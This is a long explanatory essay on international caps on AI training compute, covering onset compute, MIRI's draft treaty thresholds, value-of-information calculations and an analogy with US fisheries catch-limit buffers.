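# The value of better evidence about how much training compute makes AI dangerous

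## Training-compute caps and the unknown point where danger begins

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Several research groups have proposed one as the core of an international agreement on advanced AI. They reason that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and that a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe. Negotiators would have to pick a number, but nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. The most cautious proposals therefore set the cap below the size of training runs that companies have already carried out. A low cap is safer, but it rules out models that would have been harmless and useful. Better evidence about where danger begins could let the cap rise without adding risk, or show that it should come down. The value of that evidence depends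 on how far it could move the cap, how soon it goes out of date and how much it costs to obtain.

### Training compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it does well on a very large body of data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Chip makers advertise speed, in operations per second, but a cap limits the total number of operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week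 at full speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips the same week. Numbers this large are easier to compare in powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is one power of ten above 10^24.

The main attraction of limiting compute is that a developer can calculate how much a training run will use before starting it. For an ordinary language model, the total in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens come to about 10^24 FLOP. A limit on capabilities would address people's worries more directly, but nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Outsiders can also check compute in principle, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could count and watch. *Hardware-Level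 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

Compute tracks capability only roughly. The evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, the size of its errors in predicting data it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows. What the model can do for a user also improves, but less smoothly, and depends a lot on how the developer spent the compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which likely took less than a tenth of the original compute, and with more computation allowed for each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Heim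 and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The usual way of counting a model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. So a cap in FLOP would probably be off by around a factor of ten even if we knew where danger begins.

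Measures other than compute have problems too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is loss in another form, and base shared safety standards on it. But before training a model, a developer can choose its FLOP budget and can only forecast its perplexity. Models with the same perplexity can also differ in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity still gained capability about half as fast as the best such models did.

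### Onset compute

A cap is meant to keep training compute below the onset compute, which is the least training compute at which a specified dangerous capability appears, given the algorithms available at a stated date. The onset compute depends on both the capability and the date.

Different dangers begin at different amounts of training compute. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon may take far less compute to train than one that can carry out AI research on its own, and an AI that could overpower humanity may take more still. A cap intended to prevent all three has to be below the lowest of these amounts.

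Arithmetic is a harmless example of a capability that seemed to appear suddenly as training compute grew. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real, arguing that a test which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer will make steady improvement look sudden. The article responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right for weapons too, where a protocol either works or fails. But because the onset of a capability depends on how it is measured, it has no definite value until somebody has stated the task and the success rate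 that counts as dangerous.

The date of a measurement matters because better training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a published estimate that this requirement falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. A danger point measured with 2024 algorithms is therefore too high for 2026. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models trainable below the threshold stay non-dangerous. Algorithmic progress can break the second condition even if the legal limit does not change.

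Since nobody knows the onset compute for any of the gravest capabilities, the honest way to state a belief about it is as a probability distribution. The horizontal axis shows powers of ten, because the uncertainty is about whether the answer is 10^25 or 10^29 and hardly ever about whether it is 2 or 3 times 10^25. Three features of the distribution matter for a cap:

- The median is the point with half the probability on either side.
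- The width is the standard deviation, in powers of ten.
- The lower tail is the part where danger begins at unexpectedly little compute.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an adviser's beliefs about where danger begins follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The adviser then sees about a two-in-three chance that danger begins between 10^25 and 10^29 FLOP, and about a 7% chance that it begins below 10^24. A colleague with the same median but a standard deviation of one order of magnitude would put the chance that it begins below 10^24 at about 0.13%, so the adviser would consider a cap at 10^24 about fifty times riskier than the colleague would.

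Published distributions of this kind are rare. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its figure for the training compute of transformative AI from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the human brain and from evolution. The central estimate is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. If that range covers 90% of a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 2.4 powers of ten. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it reflects what people knew in 2020. It also concerns AI that could transform the whole economy, and narrower dangers could come much sooner. Still, the central estimate is more than twelve powers of ten above the training cap in the most cautious treaty proposal.

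### MIRI's proposed thresholds

That proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a non-profit that has long argued that artificial superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty's rules on training are as follows.

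| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer must declare the run and get approval; inspectors monitor it and can pause it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Hobbyists would not cross the lower line by accident, because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach it and two years to reach 10^24. People could keep using existing models, including larger ones, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Monitored runs could use only training techniques from an approved list, and a separate ban would cover research into better ones. MIRI hopes these two restrictions would stop the onset compute from falling.

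The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP was already below the frontier when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

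MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind the thresholds. It says "nobody knows" how high a threshold would be too high, and that it is also unknown how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. MIRI argues that scaling laws don't answer these questions, because they predict loss rather than real-world capability and assume fixed algorithms and data. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake hard.

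Not knowing where danger begins would not by itself justify so low a cap, since that point could be far above it. MIRI has two further reasons for thinking that the point might be near. First, when the team wrote, AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence of AI speeding up research inside the companies. The team did not think that the models of the time were dangerous in the sense the treaty is concerned with, but it also distrusted the tests that might have shown otherwise. Second, MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later, by which time a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same compute in 2025. Part of the gap between the cap and the frontier allows for that improvement.

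MIRI acknowledges that a threshold that is too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and its stated aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Existing models and the exceptions would reduce the loss, but the world would still go without new general-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP and whatever they might have contributed to science, medicine or ordinary work. A low cap is also harder to police, since 1,000 chips are much less noticeable than 100,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

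Even so, MIRI calls the limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms available when the agreement began. The team doesn't estimate the probability, so we can't tell how much risk it thought it was accepting, or how much more evidence it would need to accept a higher limit. Others have looked at much the same facts and chosen different limits. The bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

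Compute thresholds in existing law trigger duties but do not ban training. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce risks above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. No international cap is in force as of December 2026. That month, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) was still urging Britain to seek global guardrails with the United States and China. A September agreement between those two countries set up a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

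### When evidence is worth having

The fog analogy makes a persuasive case for stopping while the distance to the cliff is unknown. But a driver who has stopped still has somewhere to go, and would benefit from learning how far away the cliff is. Decision analysts call this benefit the value of information, meaning how much someone can expect a decision to improve if they learn a fact before deciding.

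Evidence is valuable for setting a compute cap only if some possible result would change the cap. If a treaty body would keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP whatever a study found, the study has no value for that decision, however good the science. The study has some value if a reassuring result would lead the body to allow 10^25 FLOP. How much depends on how likely that result is, how far the body can trust it, and how useful the larger models would be. A worrying result can be just as valuable. If the study found that some dangerous capability appears at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the body would lower the cap, which might prevent a disaster that the old cap would have allowed.

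So the evidence that removes the most uncertainty need not be the most useful. Proof that the onset for superintelligence lies below 10^32 FLOP would rule out a large part of many people's distributions, but it would hardly move a cap at 10^24, which is that low because danger might begin just above it. Evidence about whether danger could begin between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP covers a much smaller range but could shift the cap by one or two powers of ten. The evidence would also have to concern the capability that keeps the cap low. If that is the ability to help make biological weapons, a convincing demonstration that models trained with 10^25 FLOP cannot automate AI research would not change the cap.

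## How far a narrower estimate would raise the cap

Working out how far better evidence could move a cap takes a rule that turns beliefs about onset compute into a single limit. The simplest rule holds the risk fixed. A treaty body chooses a risk tolerance, which is the probability it will accept that the cap lies above the true onset compute. It then puts the cap at the point with exactly that much of the distribution below it. If the distribution is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, this gives

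log10(cap) = median + z × width

The median is given as an exponent, so 27 means 10^27 FLOP. The number z, from a standard statistical table, is the point on a bell curve that matches the chosen tolerance, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is zero for a tolerance of 50%, −1.28 for 10% and −2.33 for 1%. For any tolerance below 50%, the cap is below the median by an amount proportional to the width.

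Suppose, for illustration, that the median is 10^27 FLOP and the tolerance is 1%. With a width of 1.5, the cap is 3.5 powers of ten below the median, near 10^23.5 FLOP, which is a little under MIRI's limit of 10^24. With the same median and tolerance but a width of 1.0, the cap is 2.33 powers of ten below the median, near 10^24.7 FLOP, or about fifteen times higher. The higher cap would allow a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly ten times the lower cap.

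### Why a study can also lower the cap

Narrowing the width from 1.5 to 1.0 would raise the cap fifteenfold only if the median stayed at 10^27. Findings that narrow the estimate will usually move the median up or down as well, and nobody can know the direction beforehand. An adviser who expected the evidence to point to a later onset should already have a higher median.

The likely size of the move can be calculated from the two widths. The variance (the square of the width) before the study equals the variance that will remain after it plus the variance of the new median. In the example, the new median therefore has a distribution centered on 10^27, with a standard deviation of √(1.5² − 1.0²), or about 1.12 powers of ten.

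The cap rises only if the new median is above about 10^25.8, because the old cap is 2.33 powers of ten below that. There is about a 15% chance that the new median is lower and the study reduces the cap. On average the cap rises by 1.16 powers of ten, the same fifteenfold increase as before, but there is a 90% chance that the new cap would be anywhere between 10^22.8 and 10^26.5 FLOP.

Weaker studies are more likely to lower the cap. One that narrowed the width only from 1.5 to 1.4 would lower it about a third of the time, because so little narrowing can offset only a small downward shift in the estimate. A study that found the onset compute exactly would lower the cap only 1% of the time, namely when the old cap was already too high.

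None of this changes the overall risk. Whatever the study finds, the body resets the cap so that the chance of danger beginning below it, given that result, is 1%. The average over all possible results is therefore also 1%. This holds only if the body lowers the cap after a bad result. If it raised the cap after good results but left it alone after bad ones, the overall risk would be about 1.8%.

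It would be worse to raise the cap to 10^24.7 in anticipation of a study, before seeing where the median ends up, because about 6% of the original, wider distribution lies below that point. A body could also adopt the higher cap with no study at all if it accepted a risk of about 6% instead of 1%.

Narrowing helps strict regimes most. The table keeps the same illustrative median and the same study, and changes only the risk tolerance.

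| Risk tolerance | Cap at width 1.5 | Cap at width 1.0, same median | Increase | Chance that the study lowers the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^25.1 | 10^25.7 | about 4 times | 28% |
| 1% | 10^23.5 | 10^24.7 | about 15 times | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10^22.4 | 10^23.9 | about 35 times | 8% |

A body that accepts only a small risk has to set its cap far out in the lower tail of the estimate, and the position of that tail depends heavily on how wide the estimate is. If the body accepted a 50% risk, it would set the cap at the median, and narrowing the estimate would not raise the cap on average. So the most cautious people have the most compute to gain from good evidence, and a given study is least likely to lower their cap.

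### The rule in US fisheries

US fisheries managers already set legal limits in a similar way. Each fish stock has an overfishing limit, which is the catch that results from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield. Scientists can't count the fish, so they estimate the limit from survey and catch data. Since Congress changed the law in 2006, regional councils have had to keep catches below the estimate by a margin that accounts for scientific uncertainty.

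The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which covers the West Coast, represents uncertainty about the true overfishing limit as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then chooses what probability of setting the catch too high it will accept. Its *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) gives 45% as the maximum for groundfish. The formula is the same as for the cap, except that it uses natural logarithms instead of powers of ten. The resulting margin, which managers call a buffer, grows with the width of the curve.

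The width is hard to measure because it describes errors in estimating a quantity that nobody observes. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, estimated it by comparing successive assessments of the same stock. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting over 18 years, for example, gave estimates of its 1985 spawning stock that ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. For each of 17 well-studied stocks, the team averaged the estimates for each year on a logarithmic scale and measured how far the individual assessments differed from that average.

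Pooled over all the stocks, the standard deviation was 0.36 in natural logarithms, equivalent to an error of about 37%. That is twice the average error of 18% that the latest assessments implied when each was considered alone. In powers of ten, the standard deviation is only about 0.16, roughly a tenth of the width in the onset example. With a tolerance of 40%, it implied a catch limit 9% below the estimated overfishing limit. The council chose a tolerance of 45% for its best-studied stocks, which made the buffer 4%. It doubled the standard deviation for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for those with poor data.

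Ralston and colleagues called their figure a lower bound because it left out errors in forecasting the stock and in estimating the sustainable fishing rate. Privitera-Johnson (2019), in *Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management*, repeated the calculation with newer assessments and got a larger figure, 0.40. She also compared projections of the overfishing limit, which accounts for more of the possible errors. For seven stocks, this gave 0.39 to 0.43, compared with 0.29 from the original method on the same assessments.

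The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) went further. It started from 0.44, the result of projecting one year ahead with a version of the same method. It scaled this up to 0.50 because the stocks in that analysis had varied less than the full set, and it made the width grow with the age of the assessment. The council adopted the new values for the 2021–22 limits.

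For a fresh assessment of a well-studied stock, the buffer rose from 4.4% to 6.1% at a tolerance of 45%, and from 8.7% to 11.9% at 40%. The same change in width therefore raised the buffer by nearly twice as many percentage points at the stricter tolerance. In 2025 the committee proposed a further increase for stocks with high natural death rates. An advisory panel objected in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Advisory Subpanel Report on Adopt Stock Assessments* (2025) that the council's written guidelines did not clearly set out the new formula.

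New assessments have both raised and lowered catch limits. In the draft figures for 2027, calculated under the council's default rules, the buffer for chilipepper rockfish shrinks from 10% to 6.5%. The estimated overfishing limit is only 2% higher than in 2025, so most of the 6% rise in the catch limit comes from the smaller buffer. This is the favorable case, in which the estimate narrows and its median barely changes.

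For widow rockfish, the buffer also shrinks, from 8.3% to 6.5%, but the estimated overfishing limit drops from 12,254 to 4,916 tonnes, so the catch limit falls by 59%. Across all the stocks the Pacific Fishery Management Council compared, the default rules raise 11 limits and lower 17.

The same thing had already happened to shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water fish that went ten years without a full assessment. A new assessment in 2023 reduced the buffer but gave a much lower estimate of the stock. By 2025 the catch limit was 68% below its 2020 level, according to a joint staff report by the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025). In January 2026 an emergency rule, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2026), temporarily raised the limits for thornyhead and two other species.

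The joint report also considered raising the maximum tolerance from 45% to 49.9%, which would allow higher catches without any new science. For a well-studied stock, that would remove almost all of the buffer. A treaty body under pressure to raise its cap would have the same option. The fisheries system at least makes such a choice visible, because scientists determine the width as a technical matter and the council chooses the tolerance as a matter of policy.

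Buffers seem to work as managers intend. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022) found, in simulations of more than 80 catch rules on three stocks, that buffers reduced overfishing but also lowered expected catch.

A tolerance of 40% or 45% keeps the limit close to the middle of the distribution, where a mistake about the width does little harm. When the council's scientists raised the width from 0.36 to 0.50, most limits for well-studied stocks needed to change by only a few per cent. At a tolerance of 1%, the buffer would have been 57% under the old width and 69% under the new one. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* tested this kind of rule by simulating fishing on three species. The real risk varied more when the tolerance was nearer the tail, because the distribution is itself an estimate and may have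 the wrong shape or size. A cap on training compute with a 1% tolerance would depend on the tail.

### When the lower tail does not shrink

The main objection to expecting much from a narrower estimate is that the cap depends on the lower tail, which may not shrink when the estimate narrows. In a single bell curve, evidence that narrows the middle also thins the tail, but real beliefs need not follow a single bell curve. Much of the chance of an early onset may come from the possibility that the method of estimation is wrong, for example because it has missed a way to train a dangerous system with much less compute. A study that assumes the method is right can make the estimate more precise without changing the chance that the method is wrong.

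Suppose, again only for illustration, that the main model keeps its median of 10^27 FLOP but has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case onset compute is centred on 10^25 FLOP with a width of 2. The 1% cap is then about 10^23.3 FLOP whether the main model's width is 1.0 or further research cuts it to 0.5.

The reason is that the 5% chance that the main model is wrong already accounts for all of the permitted 1% risk. If the main model is wrong, there is about a one-in-five chance that danger begins below 10^23.3, and a fifth of 5% is 1%. The main model adds almost no risk at that level, whichever width it has. The next table gives the 1% cap for several combinations.

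| Chance that the main model is wrong | Width 1.5 | Width 1.0 | Width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^22.9 | 10^23.3 | 10^23.3 |
| 2.5% | 10^23.2 | 10^24.1 | 10^24.5 |
| 1% | 10^23.4 | 10^24.5 | 10^25.7 |
| 0 | 10^23.5 | 10^24.7 | 10^25.8 |

With 5% doubt, narrowing the main estimate from 1.5 to 1.0 raises the cap less than threefold, compared with fifteenfold in the simple case.

Fisheries science gives good reasons to take this seriously. In the data that Ralston and colleagues collected, the latest assessment of shortspine thornyhead had a statistical error of only 9%, tied for the smallest of the 17 stocks. Yet successive assessments of thornyhead differed more than those of any other stock, with a standard deviation of 0.92, mainly because analysts revised their view of which sizes of fish the survey and fishing gear tended to miss. There were only three assessments, so chance may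 have exaggerated the contrast. But it is a familiar problem that analysts with little data have to fix more quantities by assumption, which can make their results look more certain than those of analysts who know more.

The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015), which manages fishing on part of the East Coast, said more bluntly that the largest source of error in a stock assessment is often bias, a systematic error from wrong assumptions, while the usual statistics measure only precision. It called the Pacific council's 37% error, which it gave as 36%, a minimum. It argued that if the distribution is inaccurate, the chosen tolerance is no longer a probability of overfishing and the rule becomes an "ad hoc" way of providing a buffer.

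For stocks whose assessments did not describe the uncertainty well enough, the council's scientists used a default error of 100%. They based it largely on simulation studies, where the true size of the stock is known. With a 40% tolerance, this default gives a buffer of about 19%, roughly double the Pacific figure. The scientists added that even simulations tend to understate the error, because real stocks violate more of a model's assumptions.

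Uncertainty about onset compute is harder to measure than uncertainty about fish stocks. Ralston and colleagues could compare 81 assessments and see how far experts had disagreed with their predecessors. Nobody has a comparable series of estimates for the compute at which AI becomes dangerous, or can simulate the answer with any confidence. Both the 5% in the example and the assumption about where danger begins if the main model fails would have to come from judgement.

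### What could still justify a higher cap

People who favour a higher cap can start by questioning that second assumption, which is that if the main model is wrong, the danger point is probably lower than the model's estimate. If errors in either direction were equally likely, so that the alternative was also centred on 10^27 with a width of 2, the 1% cap would be about 10^24.4 when the main estimate has a width of 1.0. Narrowing that width to 0.5 would raise the cap to about 10^25.3.

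The gloomier assumption has some merit, though. Onset compute is a minimum, so a training method that everyone has overlooked can only lower it. But the main model might have assumed that scaling up would produce a capability that in fact needs something else, in which case its estimate would be too low. People disagree about which direction the error is likely to take, and at these tolerances the direction can matter more than the width of the estimate.

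Evidence can also reduce the doubt about the main model. At a width of 1.0, halving that doubt from 5% to 2.5% raises the cap about sixfold, to about 10^24.1. This requires a result about twice as likely if the main model is right as if it is wrong, which is not an extreme requirement. The best candidates are methods that don't share the main model's assumptions, since repeating the same kind of study would mostly repeat its mistakes. Lower doubt also makes narrowing the estimate worthwhile again. Cutting the width from 1.0 to 0.5 more than doubles the cap with 2.5% doubt, and raises it about fifteenfold with 1% doubt. But removing the doubt while the width stayed at 1.5 would raise the cap much less, so the two kinds of evidence work best together.

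A body that could not reduce the doubt might instead tolerate more risk. Increasing the tolerance from 1% to 2% would raise the cap to about 10^24.2 with the doubt still at 5%. That may be defensible if larger models are valuable enough, but it would not be based on any new evidence about danger.

The most promising way to raise the cap is to find evidence that removes part of the tail under both the main model and the alternative. Suppose a flawless test showed that the capability does not appear at 10^25 FLOP with the best methods available at the time. This would rule out every onset at or below that level. With 5% initial doubt and a main width of 1.0, the 1% cap would rise from 10^23.3 to about 10^25.1, almost seventyfold. On the example's figures, the chance of this result is about 95%.

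Such a test would have to cover the best available methods, though, not just the models that companies have trained. Tests can also miss a capability that is there, so a clean result lowers the risk by less than it seems to.

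## What a study is worth before it is run

A treaty body has to decide whether to pay for a test before it knows the result. It can work out the test's average value by asking which cap it would choose after each possible result and how much better off it would then expect to be. To do this, it has to put the benefits of a higher cap and the losses from a catastrophe on the same scale. Choosing a risk tolerance, as in the fisheries rule, is not enough.

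### Perfect and imperfect information

Decision analysts start with the best study imaginable, one that would reveal the true onset compute before the body sets the cap. The expected gain from such a study is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI. If V(c, t) is the value of cap c when danger begins at t, then

EVPI = E[max V(c, t)] − max E[V(c, t)]

E is an average over the possible onsets, weighted by their probabilities, and max means choosing the best cap. In the first term, the body learns the onset and then chooses a cap to suit it. In the second, it has to choose one cap without knowing the onset.

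Real studies give a result r that is informative but can mislead. The expected gain from one of these is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI:

EVSI = E[max E[V(c, t) | r]] − max E[V(c, t)]

The inner average uses the beliefs the body would hold after seeing r, and the outer average covers all the results the study might give. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its expected net benefit. *Value of Information*, a guide for medical statisticians, points out that this only works if benefits and costs are in the same units.

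No study can be worth more than perfect information, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is a quick way to reject proposals that cost more than they could be worth. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses EVPI to decide when to stop a clinical trial. The trial stops if continuing it would cost more than perfect information is worth. But a high EVPI doesn't show that any particular study is worth running.

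The ideas date from the 1960s. *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, which applies EVPI to conservation, credits the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer, whose *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* first came out in 1961. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a building contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid.

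### An example with three possible danger points

All the numbers in this example are invented. Danger begins at 10^25, 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. The body can cap training compute at 10^24, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. If the cap is below the level where danger begins, it yields a benefit of 0, 10 or 20, respectively. If it is above that level, it causes a loss of 1,000.

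| Cap | Danger begins at 10^25 | Danger begins at 10^27 | Danger begins at 10^29 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | −1,000 | 10 | 10 | −91 |
| 10^28 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 20 | −592 |

Without more evidence, the best choice is 10^24, which has a value of 0 and carries no risk. With perfect information, the body would gain 0, 10 or 20, depending on the answer, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 13. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 13 − 0 = 13.

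Now suppose that a laboratory offers to test whether a cap of 10^26 would be safe. If it would be, the test always says so. If danger begins at 10^25, the test ought to raise an alarm, but with probability e it misses the danger and clears the cap anyway. This e is the false-reassurance rate. A body that follows the test gains 10 in the 90% of cases where the cap is safe, and loses 1,000 when the cap is dangerous and the test misses it:

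0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × e × 1,000 = 9 − 100e

If 9 − 100e is negative, the body does better by ignoring the test and staying at 10^24. The test is therefore worth 9 − 100e or zero, whichever is greater.

A flawless test is worth 9, which is 4 less than perfect information, because the test can't distinguish an onset of 10^27 from one of 10^29. With a false-reassurance rate of 5%, the test is worth 4, so if it cost 3 the net benefit would be 1. At 9% it is worth nothing, so in this case the body should not pay anything for a test that detects the danger nine times out of ten.

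Raising the cap to 10^26 does a hundred times as much harm if that level is dangerous as it does good if the level is safe, so it makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. The body initially puts that chance at 10%. If a test that misses real danger 9% of the time finds none, the chance falls to almost exactly 1%.

More generally, the highest rate the body can tolerate is the odds that the cap is safe, multiplied by the ratio of benefit to loss. In the example, the odds are nine to one and the ratio is one to a hundred, which gives 9%. If false alarms meant that the test cleared only half of the safe cases, it would be worth at most 4.5, and the tolerable rate would fall to 4.5%.

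Raising the cap further requires a much better test. Suppose a flawless test has cleared 10^26, and the laboratory offers another for 10^28. The odds are now five to four that the higher cap is dangerous, and the extra benefit is still 10, so the body could tolerate a false-reassurance rate of only 0.8%.

### Higher stakes

If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the value of following the test becomes 9 − 1,000e, and the tolerable rate drops from 9% to 0.9%. Perfect information is still worth 13, because a body that knows the truth never sets the cap too high and so never incurs the loss. The table shows what the test is worth at different stakes.

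| False-reassurance rate | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 8.95 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 8 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 8 | 0 | 0 |

High stakes are a common argument for studying a risk more, and a good one when the studies are very reliable. But weak evidence loses its value first as the stakes rise. A body that fears extinction has less use for a fallible test than one that fears a bad accident, even though both would value knowing the truth equally.

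Higher stakes make a test more valuable, up to a point. If the loss were below 90, the body would set the cap at 10^26 without any evidence, and the main use of a test would be to warn the body against that cap. A test with a 10% false-reassurance rate is worth most, about 8.1, when the loss is 90 and the body would be indifferent between 10^24 and 10^26 without evidence. Above 90, the test's value falls, reaching zero at a loss of 900.

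### Why a little evidence can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified a general form of this problem in 1984. They showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin, even when a larger amount would be valuable. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain that in such cases people will not buy information in small quantities, and their demand for it will jump once the price is low enough.

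Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when a decision has only a few options, each option is best over a range of beliefs, so a small change of belief usually doesn't change the choice. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, call this range the confidence set and prove that information has value if and only if it has some chance of moving beliefs outside the set. In one of their examples, a person who thinks two possibilities are equally likely gains nothing from evidence that is certain to leave the probability of one of them between a third and four fifths.

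In the compute example, if a test that misses the danger one time in five found no danger, the chance of danger at 10^26 would still fall from 10% to about 2%. That is a big change in what the body believes, but the best cap is still 10^24.

Two such tests can be valuable together. If their errors are independent, both will miss the danger only 4% of the time, and the pair is worth 5 when the loss is 1,000. A third test would raise the total to 8.2. With a loss of 10,000, two tests are worth nothing and three are worth 1. A funder who judged each test separately would reject all of them. Tests that tend to miss the same dangers would add much less.

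Radner and Stiglitz's result can fail if the decision-maker starts out undecided, because weak evidence is then enough to settle the decision. It can also fail when a result is rare but conclusive. For example, a test might clear only one in ten of the safe cases but never clear a dangerous one. Most of the time the body learns little and keeps the cap at 10^24. Yet the test is worth 0.9, whatever the size of the loss, while a test that clears every safe case but also clears one dangerous case in five is worth nothing when the loss is 1,000.

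Whitmeyer argues that the value of a small amount of information depends on how you measure the amount and what form the information takes. Even a little has positive value in the form that best suits the decision, but it is almost always worthless in the worst form. For a compute cap, this favors studies that could occasionally prove a higher cap safe over studies that usually offer mild reassurance.

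The example allows only three caps, while a real body could set the cap at any level. Slightly better evidence could then justify a slightly higher cap, and the cut-off at 9% would be less sharp. But weak evidence would still be worth very little. De Lara and Gossner show that when the best choice changes smoothly with beliefs, the value of information grows roughly with the square of how far it moves those beliefs, so a study that shifts them half as far is worth about a quarter as much. The thresholds proposed by governments and campaigners are also mostly whole powers of ten, so in practice a real body may be choosing among only a few caps too.

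### Barrett's estimates for asteroids, comets and nuclear war

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applied EVPI to global catastrophic risks, events that could seriously harm or destroy civilization. Its example, which Barrett calls highly idealized, has two ways of reducing risk. One is to track asteroids and deflect any heading for Earth, which would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years. The other is to stockpile a year's food for everyone in the world, which would cost $1.8 trillion.

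Tracking works only against bright asteroids that astronomers can see in time. Barrett put the annual chance of a catastrophic impact by an undiscovered bright asteroid at about one in two million. Food would also help after a dark comet strike, which is perhaps several times as likely, though the chance could also be close to zero. It would also help after a nuclear war, which Barrett thought much more likely than either. He assumed that each measure would prevent 10% to 90% of the catastrophes it works against.

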